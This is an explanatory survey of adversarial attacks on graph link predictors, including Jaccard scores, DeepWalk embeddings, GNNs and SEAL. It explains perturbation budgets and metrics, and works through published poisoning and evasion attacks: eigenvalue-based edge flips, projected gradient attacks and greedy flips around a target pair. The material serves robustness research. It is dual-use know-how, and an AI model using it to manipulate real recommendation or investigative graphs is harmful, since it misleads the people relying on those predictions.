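# Adversarial attacks on link prediction in static and evolving graphs, and the perturbation budgets used to test them

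## What link predictors use and what an attacker can change

Link prediction uses the rest of a graph to estimate whether an edge joins two of its nodes or will join them later. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, such as people and friendships, papers and citations, or proteins and their interactions. Recorded graphs are rarely complete and many keep growing, so the same method can find unrecorded edges or predict future ones. *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction* (Bi, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) lists among its uses the inference of missing biological interactions and the recommendation of friends and products.

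An adversarial attack on link prediction makes small, deliberate changes to a graph so that the predictor gets an answer wrong. A seller might use one to have a product shown to people with no interest in it. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (2018) proposes using such attacks to protect privacy by preventing outsiders from inferring a relationship. Attackers can change node attributes as well as edges, but changes to edges are more common in the literature.

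### How a predictor scores a pair

Every predictor takes a pair of nodes and returns a number, and a higher number means a likelier edge. The oldest methods use a fixed formula with nothing to learn. The common-neighbours score counts the nodes adjacent to both x and y. The Jaccard score divides that count by the number of nodes adjacent to at least one of them:

$$J(x,y)=\frac{|\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)|}{|\Gamma(x)\cup\Gamma(y)|}$$

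Here Γ(x) is the set of x's neighbours. Two people who each have five friends and share four of them score much higher than two celebrities who have thousands of acquaintances and share four.

Other formulas weight the shared neighbours. Resource allocation sums 1/k over them, where k is a neighbour's degree (its number of edges), on the reasoning that a mutual friend who knows everybody is weak evidence. *Why Weighting Matters* (Shi and Meyer, 2026) derives this rule from a model in which nodes have positions in a curved space and edges join nearby nodes. For shared neighbours of high degree, weights proportional to 1/k give the least noisy estimate of how close two nodes are. An attacker can raise the score of x and y most by linking x to a neighbour of y that has few edges. Linking x to a neighbour with no other edges adds 1/2 to the score, compared with 0.001 for one that ends up with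 1,000 edges.

Instead of using a formula, a graph embedding method learns a list of numbers for each node so that nodes close in the graph get similar lists. It then scores a pair of nodes by the inner product of their lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. DeepWalk, a well-known example, treats random walks over the graph as sentences whose words are nodes. Once the method has learned the lists, it makes predictions without using the graph.

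A graph neural network (GNN) computes a node's representation from those of its neighbours. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction*, write one layer as

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(l)}h_v^{(l)}+\sum_{u\in\Gamma(v)}W^{(l)}h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node v after l layers, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The process starts from the node's own features. After k layers a node holds information from its k-hop neighbourhood, as Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. A graph autoencoder uses such a network to produce the lists of numbers and then takes their inner product, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, as the probability of an edge.

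Older formulas can still compete with GNNs. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023) retested the main methods under one set-up in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*. On ogbl-collab, a graph of scientific collaborations, the common-neighbours formula ranked 61.4% of the true links in the top 50 against a fixed set of absent pairs, compared with 55.0% for the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN.

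### Why nearby edges matter so much

All of these predictors depend mainly on the edges near the pair, which makes them easy to mislead. The formulas for common neighbours and Jaccard use only the edges of x and y. A two-layer GNN uses features only from nodes within two hops of x or y.

Scores that sum over the whole graph may be less safe than they look, because some depend mostly on edges near the pair. The Katz index, for example, counts every walk between x and y, weighting a walk of length l by β^l, where β is a small number. *Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang and Chen, 2018), which introduced the GNN-based predictor SEAL, proved that Katz and several other whole-graph scores can be approximated from the edges within h hops of the pair. Under mild conditions, the error shrinks at least exponentially as h grows.

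With β = 0.0005, which they give as a typical setting, and a graph whose busiest node has 100 edges, their bound caps the error from ignoring everything beyond two hops at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. An attacker who creates one common neighbour adds β², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, to the score, which is about fifteen times that cap.

Embeddings are less local, because changing an edge anywhere in the graph alters the training data. But the training signal for x's list comes mostly from walks that pass through x, all of which use x's own edges.

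How much the edges matter also depends on what else the model can use. On the citation graph Cora, Li and colleagues tested a plain neural network that uses only node features. Its AUC (the chance that a true link outscores an absent one) was 95.3%, against 95.0% for the GCN, and changing the edges after training could not affect its predictions. On the protein graph ogbl-ppa, the same kind of network ranked under 0.5% of true links in the top 100, against 29.6% for the GCN and 49.3% for resource allocation. The edges carry nearly all the signal in ogbl-ppa, so an attacker who can change them has a lot of influence over the predictions.

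A new shared neighbour does not always make a link more likely. Zhang and Chen give the example of protein-interaction networks, where two proteins with many common neighbours are less likely to interact. A predictor that has learned this from the data would lower a pair's score when an added edge gives the pair another common neighbour, so the attacker has to know whether common neighbours raise or lower the model's score.

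### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model trains on it, while an evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. This distinction doesn't apply to similarity scores, which have no training stage. Embeddings scored by inner product don't use the graph after training, so changing an edge has no effect until someone relearns the embeddings, and only poisoning can work. A GNN is vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

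Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) judge in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* that poisoning mostly works poorly, because retraining softens the effect of the changes. Poisoning is still studied more often, and one reason they give is that in much of graph learning the test cases are already part of the graph during training. This is true of link prediction on a single static graph, where the operator usually trains on the same graph used to make predictions, so an attacker's edges affect both training and prediction.

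Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients measure how much the loss would change if each input changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this and can at most submit queries and observe the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the learned weights.

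Attackers without access to the target model often train their own surrogate model, build a white-box attack against it, and then use the same altered graph on the target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that changes designed for the surrogate also succeed against the target.

Chen and colleagues distinguish what an attacker knows about the model from what the attacker knows about the graph. They observe that most studies give the attacker perfect knowledge of the data, including every edge, every feature and even the true labels. An attack that is black-box with respect to the model may therefore still require a complete copy of the social network under attack. Chen and colleagues call the assumption of perfect knowledge impractical but defend it as a way to find a system's weak points.

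### Measuring the damage

To test a predictor, researchers hide some of the known edges, often a tenth, train it on the rest and check whether it scores the hidden edges higher than pairs with no recorded edge. Some of those pairs may be real but unrecorded links, so the test labels are approximate.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true link outscores a randomly chosen absent pair, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing. Average precision (AP) goes down the ranked list of pairs and combines precision (the share of pairs so far that are true links) with recall (the share of all true links found so far):

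$$AP=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here P and R are precision and recall at the n-th cut-off. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over true links, of one divided by the link's rank against a set of absent pairs. That set is usually a sample. For example, *CAT* (2025), a paper on predicting trust between users, draws 100 absent pairs at random for each true link.

Suppose three true links, each ranked against its own 100 absent pairs, land at ranks 1, 4 and 10. The MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45. If an attack pushes the top link down to rank 2, MRR falls by more than a third, to 0.283, while AUC over the same rankings falls only from 0.960 to 0.957. If the attack instead pushes the link at rank 10 down to rank 50, AUC falls to 0.827 and MRR only to 0.423. Two papers could therefore correctly report the same attack as severe or negligible, depending on whether they used MRR or AUC.

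On the citation graph Pubmed, Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 98.7% for the GCN but an MRR of 19.9%. The two differ partly because the randomly drawn absent pairs almost never shared a neighbour, which made them easy to rule out. A true link with exactly one common neighbour has a higher common-neighbours score than nearly all such pairs. If an attacker deletes one of the two edges that run through that neighbour, the link ties with nearly all of them, and its contribution to AUC falls from about 1 to about 0.5.

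Bi and colleagues compared 12 measures over 25 algorithms and 340 networks and found that most measures differ in which algorithm they rank best. They recommend reporting AUC alongside a measure from the precision-recall family, which includes average precision.

These measures suit an attacker who wants to degrade the predictor as a whole. For an attacker targeting a particular link, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts under a fixed budget. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the definition of success, which might be a score crossing 0.5 or merely falling. Chen and colleagues also describe the average number of modified links, which includes the changes spent on failures. If an attacker with a limit of ten changes succeeds on half the targets after four changes each and fails on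 the others after using all ten, the average is seven.

### The attack as a search within a budget

Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, give a formulation that covers poisoning and evasion at once. For link prediction it reads

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_{(u,v)\in T}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(u,v;\hat G),\,y_{uv}\big)$$

$$\text{with}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(u,v)\in S}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(u,v;G'),\,y_{uv}\big)$$

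G is the clean graph, before the attacker changes it, and Ĝ is the altered graph. Φ(G) is the set of altered graphs that the rules allow. T holds the target links and S the training pairs, while y is 1 for a true link and 0 for an absent one. The loss 𝓛 grows as the predictor's score f moves away from y. In the first line, the attacker chooses the permitted graph that makes the predictor most wrong about the targets, pushing true links toward low scores and absent links toward high ones. The second line is ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ* that best fit the training graph G′. The attack is poisoning if G′ = Ĝ and evasion if G′ = G.

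Poisoning is harder to solve exactly than evasion, because every candidate graph would require retraining the model. Even for evasion, the search is enormous. A graph of 2,000 nodes has about two million node pairs, and there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose five of them. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025), which covers node-classification GNNs, notes that the corresponding verification problems are NP-complete even for one fixed network. Attackers therefore take shortcuts, most commonly computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each possible edge and changing the edge with the largest value.

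Almost everything about how severe an attack looks depends on Φ(G). The usual rule is a perturbation budget, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. Let A be the adjacency matrix of the clean graph, with a 1 for each pair that has an edge and a 0 for every other pair, and let Â be the same matrix after the attack. A global budget Δ limits the total number of edge flips, meaning edges added where there were none or deleted where there was one:

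$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-\hat A_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

The perturbation rate, which most papers report, is Δ as a percentage of the number of edges in the clean graph. A local budget limits the changes around one node or one target link, and authors often base it on the node's degree. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses both a global budget for the graph and a separate local budget for each node.

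Counting flips treats them all as equal, which they seldom are in practice. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shop's purchase records, where an attacker can add an edge by buying something but cannot delete a past purchase. Sun, Dou and colleagues complain that most papers do not justify the size of their budgets with any real application. For graphs that change over time, they suggest basing the limit on how much the graph normally changes. Some attacks also obey an unnoticeability constraint, which is meant to keep the altered graph similar to the clean one, for instance by preserving its degree distribution.

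### One edge, counted two ways

If two nodes x and y have three neighbours each and share one of them, they have five distinct neighbours between them and a Jaccard score of 1/5. An attacker who may not change the pair x–y itself can still add an edge from x to another of y's neighbours. The nodes then share two of the same five neighbours, so this one flip doubles the score to 2/5.

If the graph has 10,000 edges, the perturbation rate is 0.01%. Measured against the summed degree of x and y, which was six, the same change is one in six. More flips at x take the score further:

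| Change at x | Jaccard score of x and y | Share of the graph's 10,000 edges | Flips against the summed degree of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 | 0% | 0 |
| Add one edge to a neighbour of y | 2/5 | 0.01% | 1 in 6 |
| Add edges to both unshared neighbours of y | 3/5 | 0.02% | 2 in 6 |
| Add both, and delete x's two unshared edges | 1 | 0.04% | 4 in 6 |

In the last row, x and y have identical neighbourhoods, and the predictor gives them the highest possible score. A global budget of 1% allows 100 flips in this graph, enough to do the same to 25 such pairs. A local budget of three flips at x, equal to its original degree, rules out the last row but permits the two above it.

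## Poisoning the graph behind DeepWalk embeddings

An attacker targeting a Jaccard score can work out by hand which edge to add. DeepWalk seems harder to attack because it learns embeddings from random walks, so testing a candidate edge appears to require new walks and retraining. In 2018 and 2019, two teams avoided this by using a proof that DeepWalk approximately factorises a matrix that anyone with the graph can compute. They could then estimate an edge's effect from the matrix alone. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, already calls one of these attacks a classic.

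### DeepWalk as matrix factorisation

DeepWalk pairs each node on a random walk with the nodes up to T steps before or after it. It then adjusts the node embeddings so that these pairs have high inner products. For each pair, it also draws b random pairs and lowers their inner products.

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, proved that as the walks grow longer this training amounts to factorising the logarithm of

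$$M=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{bT}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\Big)D^{-1},\qquad P=D^{-1}A$$

D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, vol(G) is the sum of all degrees, and the (i, j) entry of $P^r$ is the probability that a walker starting at i is at j after r steps. Suppose node j accounts for 0.1% of all steps but 2% of the steps near i. The ratio is 20, and dividing it by b = 5 gives an entry of 4 in M. DeepWalk's training then pushes the inner product of the vectors for i and j towards log 4, about 1.39. Each node has two vectors, one as the centre of a window and one as a neighbour in it, and link predictors usually keep only the first. The proof assumes an undirected, connected graph that is not bipartite, meaning its nodes can't be split into two groups with every edge running between the groups.

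Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, used this result to replace training with a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD breaks a matrix into layers and gives each a singular value, which measures how much the layer contributes. An embedding with K numbers per node keeps the K layers with the largest singular values. Before taking logarithms, Bojchevski and Günnemann raised every entry of M below 1 to 1, because M contains many zeros and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

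### From two levels to one

The attacker knows the whole graph and the model, and may flip f edges anywhere. As usual in poisoning, the problem has two levels. Training finds Z*, the embedding with the lowest loss 𝓛 on the altered graph Â, and the attacker looks for the  that maximizes this loss.

Training, the inner problem, now has a known answer. The best embedding with K numbers per node leaves an error made up of exactly the singular values σ that it drops:

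$$\mathcal L(\hat A,Z^*)=\Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{|V|}\sigma_p^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

The attacker can compute this loss from the graph without sampling random walks or training embeddings, so only the search over changes to the graph remains. However, the loss measures how poorly K-dimensional embeddings summarise the altered graph, not how well they predict the clean graph's links. An attack could therefore raise the loss substantially without making link predictions much worse.

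### The formula for one edge flip

The search would still need a decomposition for every candidate flip, and the version of Cora that they used has 2,810 nodes and so 3.9 million pairs. They avoid this by tracking eigenvalues. Leaving out the constants in M gives $S=(\sum_r P^r)D^{-1}$, and they show that

$$S=U\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}\Lambda^r\Big)U^{\top}$$

where U and Λ contain the solutions u and λ of $Au=\lambda Du$. The λ are generalised eigenvalues, and each u has a scale such that $u^{\top}Du=1$. Once the attacker knows the new λ after a flip, the sum of powers costs almost nothing.

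Flipping the pair (i, j) changes two entries of A and two of D, each by Δw, which is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one. First-order perturbation theory holds the eigenvectors still while the eigenvalues move. It gives $\lambda'\approx\lambda+u^{\top}(\Delta A-\lambda\,\Delta D)u$, which works out as

$$\Delta\lambda=\Delta w\,\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big)$$

The new eigenvalue therefore takes a handful of multiplications.

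A path of three nodes a–b–c makes a good test, because the true answer is easy to find. Adding the missing edge a–c turns the path into a triangle:

| Eigenvalue of the path | u at a, b, c | Predicted change | Predicted eigenvalue | True eigenvalue of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/√2, 0, −1/√2 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| −1 | 1/2, −1/2, 1/2 | +1 | 0 | −1/2 |

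The formula predicts eigenvalues of 1, 0 and −1, the same three numbers that the path started with, while the true ones are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. It gets the direction of both changes right and makes each twice as large as it should be. (The path is bipartite, so the proof about DeepWalk does not cover it, but the eigenvalue formula does not need that condition.)

The estimate fails here because the graph has only two edges, so adding a third increases the number of edges by half. The formula does much better on a graph of 101 nodes, all joined to one another by 5,050 edges. Deleting the edge between two of them moves one eigenvalue from −0.01 to 0. The formula gives −0.0001, so its error is 1% of the change. It is a first-order estimate, so it is good when one edge is a small part of the graph.

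Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their formula on Cora by using it to predict the eigenvalues after each of 5,000 random flips. The errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues, but a single flip barely moves most eigenvalues of a graph this size, so a formula that always predicted no change might also look accurate. Their other check is more convincing. Across 20,000 candidate flips, the loss they estimated from the formula had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss, compared with 0.11 for an estimate from gradients.

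### Choosing the flips

The estimated eigenvalues give an upper bound on each singular value of S, namely the absolute value of $\sum_r\lambda^r$ divided by the smallest degree in the graph. The attack estimates the loss from these bounds. It ignores the logarithm because the two researchers knew of no tool for working out how the changes would affect its result.

The attack then scores each candidate flip on its own, sorts the scores and takes the top f. For deletions, the candidates are all edges except one random edge per node, which is kept so that no node ends up isolated. For additions, the candidates are 20,000 absent pairs drawn at random, about 0.5% of the absent pairs in Cora. Adding several times as many random edges as needed and then using the formula to delete the surplus worked better than picking additions directly.

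Scoring edge flips separately ignores how they interact, and two flips that each do damage alone may do little more damage together than one of them would. Periodically recomputing the exact eigenvalues brought no benefit in the experiments.

To test whether a higher loss meant a worse embedding, they trained a classifier to predict each node's category from the poisoned embeddings. On PolBlogs, a graph of political blogs, adding 6% more edges cut classification performance by more than 23%. The loss was an imperfect guide to this damage, since deleting edges between high-degree nodes raised the loss more than the other simple baselines did but did not harm classification the most. They also found no simple rule for identifying the edges the attack chose. The top 1,000 on Cora joined nodes of low, medium and high degree, and their centrality (a measure of an edge's importance in the network)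 was similar to that of other edges.

Real attackers rarely control a whole network, so they also marked 10%, 25% or 50% of Cora's nodes at random as out of reach and discarded every flip that touched one. With half the nodes out of reach, only about a quarter of the node pairs can still be flipped. The attack damaged classification less as the share of unreachable nodes grew, but it still did some damage at 50% and beat the baselines at every level.

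### The link experiment on Cora

A separate attack is aimed at link prediction. Its target pairs are a random 10% of Cora's edges (roughly 800) and three times as many node pairs without an edge (roughly 2,400). The attacker tries to make the edges score low and the other pairs score high, and may not flip any target pair.

The attack first trains an embedding without the target edges. For each candidate edge flip, it estimates the new embedding with a formula for the change in the eigenvectors, then computes the average precision (AP) on the target pairs. It keeps the f flips with the lowest estimated AP. To test the attack, DeepWalk is retrained on the altered graph and the AP is measured again.

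Flipping about 12.5% of Cora's edges lowered performance by almost 10%, significantly more than any baseline did. Deletions worked better than additions. The attack used around 1,000 flips against some 3,200 predictions, which is hard to call a small change, and the attacker had the full graph, the model and the right answer for every target pair.

The paper gives Cora 15,962 edges, but this figure counts each undirected edge twice in the adjacency matrix, once as $A_{ij}$ and once as $A_{ji}$. Cora has 7,981 edges, and 250 flips equal 3.1% of that number, which is the percentage listed in the paper's results. Dividing by 15,962 would give 1.6%.

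The paper also doubles the edge count for Citeseer, another citation graph, listing 7,336 edges where *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2022) counts 3,668. *VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) has the right count for Cora but gives Citeseer 7,388 edges. It describes a budget of 1,000 flips as 18.74%, but 1,000 flips is 27% of 3,668 edges.

### Transfer to other methods

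To test transfer, Bojchevski and Günnemann deleted the edges that their general attack ranked highest and retrained several methods on the result. Two are versions of DeepWalk, one using the SVD and one using the original training on walks. node2vec is a relative of DeepWalk with biased walks, spectral embedding uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, and label propagation spreads known labels along edges. The last is the GCN. The table gives the change in F1 score, in percent, compared with the clean graph:

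| Edges deleted | DeepWalk (SVD) | DeepWalk (walks) | node2vec | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 250 (3.1%) | −3.59 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora, 500 (6.3%) | −5.22 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | −7.59 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −3.58 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | −9.68 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |

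These F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, measure node classification, in this case predicting a paper's research field. The table shows that the damage transfers between methods on that task, but not whether it also affects link prediction.

Deleting the 250 most central edges of Cora lowered the performance of both versions of DeepWalk by less than 0.7%, so the attack clearly beat that baseline there. The GCN results are erratic. On Cora, the GCN's performance fell less after 500 deletions than after 250, and the baseline with 250 deletions lowered it more (−6.33) than the attack did.

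node2vec suffered less than DeepWalk on Cora, but on Citeseer there was little between them. *Robustness of shallow graph embedding methods for community detection* (2024) found node2vec the more stable of the two under random and targeted changes, again on a task other than link prediction.

### Attacking the links directly

Sun, Tang and colleagues mainly targeted link prediction in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018). They attacked DeepWalk and LINE. Qiu and colleagues showed that LINE is the special case of DeepWalk with a window of one step.

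Their attacker has one of two goals. An integrity attack raises or lowers the score of one chosen pair. An availability attack lowers the AP over a whole test set. They divide integrity attacks into direct attacks, which change only edges that touch the target pair, and indirect attacks, which change only edges that do not.

The method, projected gradient descent, lets each entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1, as if an edge could be partly present, and moves the entries in the direction that most helps the attacker. In an availability attack, the attacker minimises the sum of the true links' scores minus the sum of the absent pairs' scores.

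The gradient has to pass from the adjacency matrix A to the matrix Z that DeepWalk factorises, then to the embedding X, then to the scores. The middle step looks difficult because X comes out of training. But once training has finished, each node's list $X_i$ is the best least-squares fit to row i of Z, given the neighbour lists Y, so

$$\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}}=\Big(\sum_{j'\in\Omega_i}Y_{j'}Y_{j'}^{\top}\Big)^{-1}Y_j$$

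where Ω_i is the set of non-zero entries in row i. The calculation treats the node degrees as constants, which is another approximation. Absent edges start at a small value such as 0.001, because an entry of exactly 0 would get no gradient. At the end the attacker adds the absent pairs whose values came closest to 1, or deletes the edges whose values came closest to 0.

The attacker could not flip the test pairs themselves. AP on those pairs fell as follows:

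| Graph and method | Clean | 25 edges added | 100 added | 300 added | 300 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.666 | 0.503 | 0.835 |
| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.810 | 0.601 | 0.433 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.788 | 0.570 | 0.880 |

The test set has as many absent pairs as true links, so guessing would score about 0.5. With 300 chosen edges added, DeepWalk did no better than guessing on Cora and worse than guessing on Citeseer. Adding 300 random edges to Cora left DeepWalk's score at 0.922. Deletions did much less damage. For LINE on Citeseer, the score was 0.880 after 300 chosen deletions, only slightly lower than the 0.893 after 300 random ones.

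Three hundred edges are 8.2% of the 3,668 edges in Citeseer. The paper lists 2,708 edges for Cora, which looks like a mistake because Cora also has 2,708 nodes. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts 5,278 edges in the 2,708-node version, so 300 edges are 5.7% of the total and 25 edges are about 0.5%.

Adding 25 edges cut DeepWalk's AP by 9%, roughly what the link attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann achieved with 1,000 flips. The two experiments used different versions of Cora, different test pairs and different embedding sizes, so the forty-to-one ratio is not a fair measure of the gap, but a gap that wide is probably due partly to the method. Sun, Tang and colleagues adjust all the entries together, while Bojchevski and Günnemann's eigenvalue attack scores each flip separately. Sun, Tang and colleagues also found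 that adding edges did more damage than deleting them, the opposite of the earlier link result. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows which test pairs are real, and the AP figures measure the harm to those same pairs.

The integrity attacks targeted 32 node pairs in each setting. When the attacker could change the target pair's own edges, the method raised the pair's score mostly by linking each node to the other's neighbours, which also raises a Jaccard score. A simple baseline, which links both nodes to the nodes that personalised PageRank (a walk-based measure of closeness) ranks highest, did about as well, so an attacker with this goal hardly needs the gradient. When the attacker could not change the pair's own edges, the method linked the neighbours of one node to the neighbours of the other, and a few such edges were enough to move the score.

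Another test of the attack used a graph of 1,000 authors, half from machine learning and data mining and half from computer security. Only 3.6% of its edges cross between the fields. When the goal was to damage predictions overall, 39 of the attack's top 40 new edges connected authors from different fields. When the target was a pair of Stanford professors, one from each field, deleting five edges that touched neither of them cut their similarity from 0.67 to 0.37. The two edges that the method ranked highest lay on the shortest path between the professors.

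The transfer test measures the link prediction average precision (AP) of five methods after 200 edges are changed to attack one method. The five are DeepWalk, LINE, node2vec, spectral clustering and a graph autoencoder. Added edges transferred better than deletions, and changes designed to attack DeepWalk transferred best. The graph autoencoder was more robust than the other four.

### Later tests of poisoned embeddings

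Researchers who reran the eigenvalue attack on link prediction got little out of it. Gupta and Chakraborty used it to delete 1,000 of Cora's edges, again about 12.5%, and compared it with random deletion. AP started at 0.95 for every method below:

| Embedding method | Eigenvalue attack | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk (SVD) | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DeepWalk (walks) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| node2vec | 0.90 | 0.91 |
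| LINE | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Their own attack, which uses node labels, reached between 0.89 and 0.91 on the same four, so it too barely beat random deletion on Cora. On an artificial network, DeepWalk's link predictions even improved after every kind of poisoning they tried.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on DeepWalk with a different measure. Under the eigenvalue attack, DeepWalk's AUC on Cora was 0.885 with a budget of 1% of the edges, 0.887 with 5% and 0.881 with 10%, so raising the budget tenfold made almost no difference. Their own attack, designed for embeddings that a GNN learns by comparing randomly altered copies of a graph, lowered DeepWalk's AUC to 0.839 at 10%. It retrains its model after every flip to take account of the earlier ones, so 100 flips take 100 rounds of training, while the eigenvalue attack takes seconds.

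These reruns appear to use the general attack, which is designed to raise the embedding loss, rather than the version that targets chosen links. They therefore don't refute the 10% result on Cora, but they suggest that a graph can become harder to compress without its links becoming much harder to predict.

Mara and colleagues compared nine embedding methods, including DeepWalk, under simple attacks that pick edges by degree or similar properties. Their closest task to link prediction was network reconstruction, which uses an embedding of the attacked graph to tell the clean graph's edges from absent pairs. Reconstruction was much more robust than node classification, and on a Facebook graph most methods kept an AUC close to 1 under a wide range of random changes. However, they tested classification on Cora and Citeseer, where nodes average about four edges, and reconstruction on graphs where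 nodes average 27 and 44. Denser graphs have more redundant edges, so the task may explain only part of the difference in robustness.

Other attacks require less knowledge or target different models. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) describes how to attack five embedding models without using labels or the models' predictions. More recent poisoning studies, such as *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), mostly concern graph autoencoders.

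Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, studied the effect of single link flips on conditional network embedding, which directly produces a probability for every link. For each flip, they compared the probabilities before and after retraining using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A first-order estimate can't capture a flip's effect because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean graph, where its slope is zero. They therefore derived a second-order estimate, which took about a thousandth of a second per flip on a 1,222-node graph, compared with 45 seconds for retraining.

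On a network of 105 political books linked by shared purchases, the most disruptive deletion listed scored 16.91, about 500 times as high as the least disruptive, at 0.033, though each uses one flip of a perturbation budget. The disruptive flips mostly added or removed edges between books of different political leanings, much like the cross-field edges in the author network. The least disruptive flips were between books of the same leaning whose lists were already close together.

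They also retrained only the two nodes at the ends of the flipped edge while every other node kept its old list. On the four networks with 297 to 1,222 nodes, this ranked the flips almost exactly as full retraining did, with a score above 0.99 where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 105-book network the score was 0.97. In the larger networks, then, most of a flip's effect on this method's predictions involves the two nodes it touches.

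## Hiding or faking a single link against SEAL

SEAL, the GNN-based predictor from Zhang and Chen, is a more convenient target than DeepWalk for an attacker interested in one pair of nodes. It scores each pair from a small piece of the graph around it, and the attacker can see the effect of a changed edge by running the trained model again. DeepWalk learns vectors for all nodes at once, so the attacker has to estimate how retraining will move two vectors among thousands.

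Lin, Ji and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks*, trained SEAL on clean graphs and then changed edges near chosen pairs. Their attacker hides a true link or fakes an absent one, but may not flip the target pair itself. In one of their examples, members of a criminal network want to keep a tie out of an investigator's predictions. The attack is a white-box evasion attack, and the attacker has the complete graph.

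### How SEAL classifies a pair

For a pair of nodes x and y, SEAL takes every node within h hops of x or y and all the edges among those nodes. Zhang and Chen call this the enclosing subgraph. SEAL removes the edge between x and y if there is one, because it would reveal the answer. A GNN then classifies the subgraph as link or no link.

Nothing in the subgraph itself marks which two nodes are the pair, so SEAL gives each node a label computed from its distances to x and y:

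$$f=1+\min(d_x,d_y)+\lfloor d/2\rfloor\big(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+(d\bmod 2)-1\big),\qquad d=d_x+d_y$$

Under this scheme, x and y get the label 1, a shared neighbour gets 2, and a node one hop from x and two from y gets 3. The labels increase with distance, and a node with no path to x or to y gets 0.

SEAL trains on known edges and an equal number of unlinked node pairs, so it learns which patterns go with a link in that graph. On a graph of internet routers, the common-neighbours formula had an AUC of 56.4%, compared with 96.4% for SEAL. Zhang and Chen set h, the number of hops, to 1 or 2 because a third hop typically brought no gain.

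An edge outside the subgraph can't affect the score. An edge inside it can change both the adjacency matrix and the node labels that the GNN takes as input. Suppose z is a neighbour of x and two hops from y, so its label is 3. Adding an edge from z to y changes that label to 2. The labels come from counting hops, which has no gradient, so Lin and colleagues try edge flips one at a time.

They consider only edges with at least one end within h − 1 hops of x or y. With h = 1, that means edges at x or y. This rule excludes some flips that would change SEAL's input, such as deleting an edge between two neighbours of x, which also lies in the 1-hop subgraph.

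### Two ways to search

Let $c$ be SEAL's prediction on the clean graph and $c'$ the opposite prediction, and let $F_c$ and $F_{c'}$ be the log-probabilities that the GNN assigns to them. The attacker looks for flips that maximize $F_{c'}-F_c$, and SEAL's prediction changes when this difference is positive.

The greedy method tries every permitted flip, runs SEAL on each resulting subgraph and keeps the flip that gives the largest difference. It then extracts the subgraph again and repeats until SEAL's prediction changes or the budget runs out. Each flipped edge must have one end near the pair and the other at a node the attacker controls. PB, the same graph as PolBlogs, has 1,222 nodes, so an attacker who controls all of them has about 2,400 flips to try at every step, even with h = 1.

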